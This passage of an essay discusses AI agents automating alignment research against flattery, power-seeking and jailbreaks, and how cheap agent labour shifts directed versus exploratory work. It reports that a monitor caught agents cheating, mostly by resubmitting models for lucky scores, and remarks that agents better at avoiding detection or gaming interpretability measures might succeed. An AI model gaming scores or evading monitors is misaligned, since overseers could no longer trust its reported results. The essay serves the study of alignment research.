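The agents explored rather narrowly. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own honest answers, which is the dominant approach in the literature. When another AI system rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the resulting method generalised much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Giving each agent a different starting point helped a lot in April but made no difference in August. The August agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may already have provided the variety.

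A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from confirmed cheating, though an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have done better.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit measured only the faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the score is only weak evidence of the model's alignment in general.

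### What cheap research labour changes

Anna, who is working on a steering vector against flattery, now competes with these agents. Like her, they try one variation after another and keep whatever raises the score, and one hour of her pay would buy more than 37 hours of an agent's time. Directed work has become more productive for the field, but an extra person doing it by hand adds less than before.

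In the invented example, suppose agents take over most directed work, so that a person who joins them adds 0.1 units per half-year instead of 0.5. Exploration then overtakes directed work after about 2.2 years instead of four, with the same two-year delay. But if the person directs a team of agents and her yield doubles from 0.5 to 1 unit per half-year, exploration never catches up, even with a delay of only six months. Agents can therefore favour exploration for one researcher and directed work for another, depending on whether they replace the researcher or work for her.

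Agents can also explore, but someone or something has to sort their findings, so producing many findings can replace research taste only where checking them is cheap. Both of Anthropic's studies used a score for this. If 1,601 findings about a model's activations had no score, and a person needed an hour to judge each, judging them all would cost about $240,000 at the rate Anthropic paid its researchers. Auditing agents raise a milder version of this problem when people have to read the suspicious transcripts.

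Agents might help curiosity-driven research most by putting its findings to use. An agent that surveys the literature before every project may notice an old result that no busy person would have remembered. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the direction that interpretability research had found to control refusal. That finding was already well known, so the example only hints that agents could recover forgotten ones. Chen and colleagues also propose a system that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. If it worked, agents could be repairing a fault the month after somebody stumbled on it.

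Wen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. The agents therefore can't work on faults that nobody has noticed, and they make slower progress on faults that appear only after a model has worked alone for days, because each attempt takes so long. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Building a good evaluation is goal-driven work, but it often begins when someone notices a model doing something odd.

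Ambitious interpretability might gain more from AI agents than its critics expect, because a computer can score Gao's measures. Agents could search continuously for simpler and more faithful circuits. They would have to start with one of the weaker measures, and would certainly look for ways to cheat on it.

This suggests that the important distinction for people choosing projects is whether a computer can grade the work. A computer couldn't grade Ben's puzzle about jobs at first, but once he has written down his prediction, an agent can test it. Deciding whether a real model was scheming or confused is strongly goal-driven research, but nobody has a benchmark for it yet.
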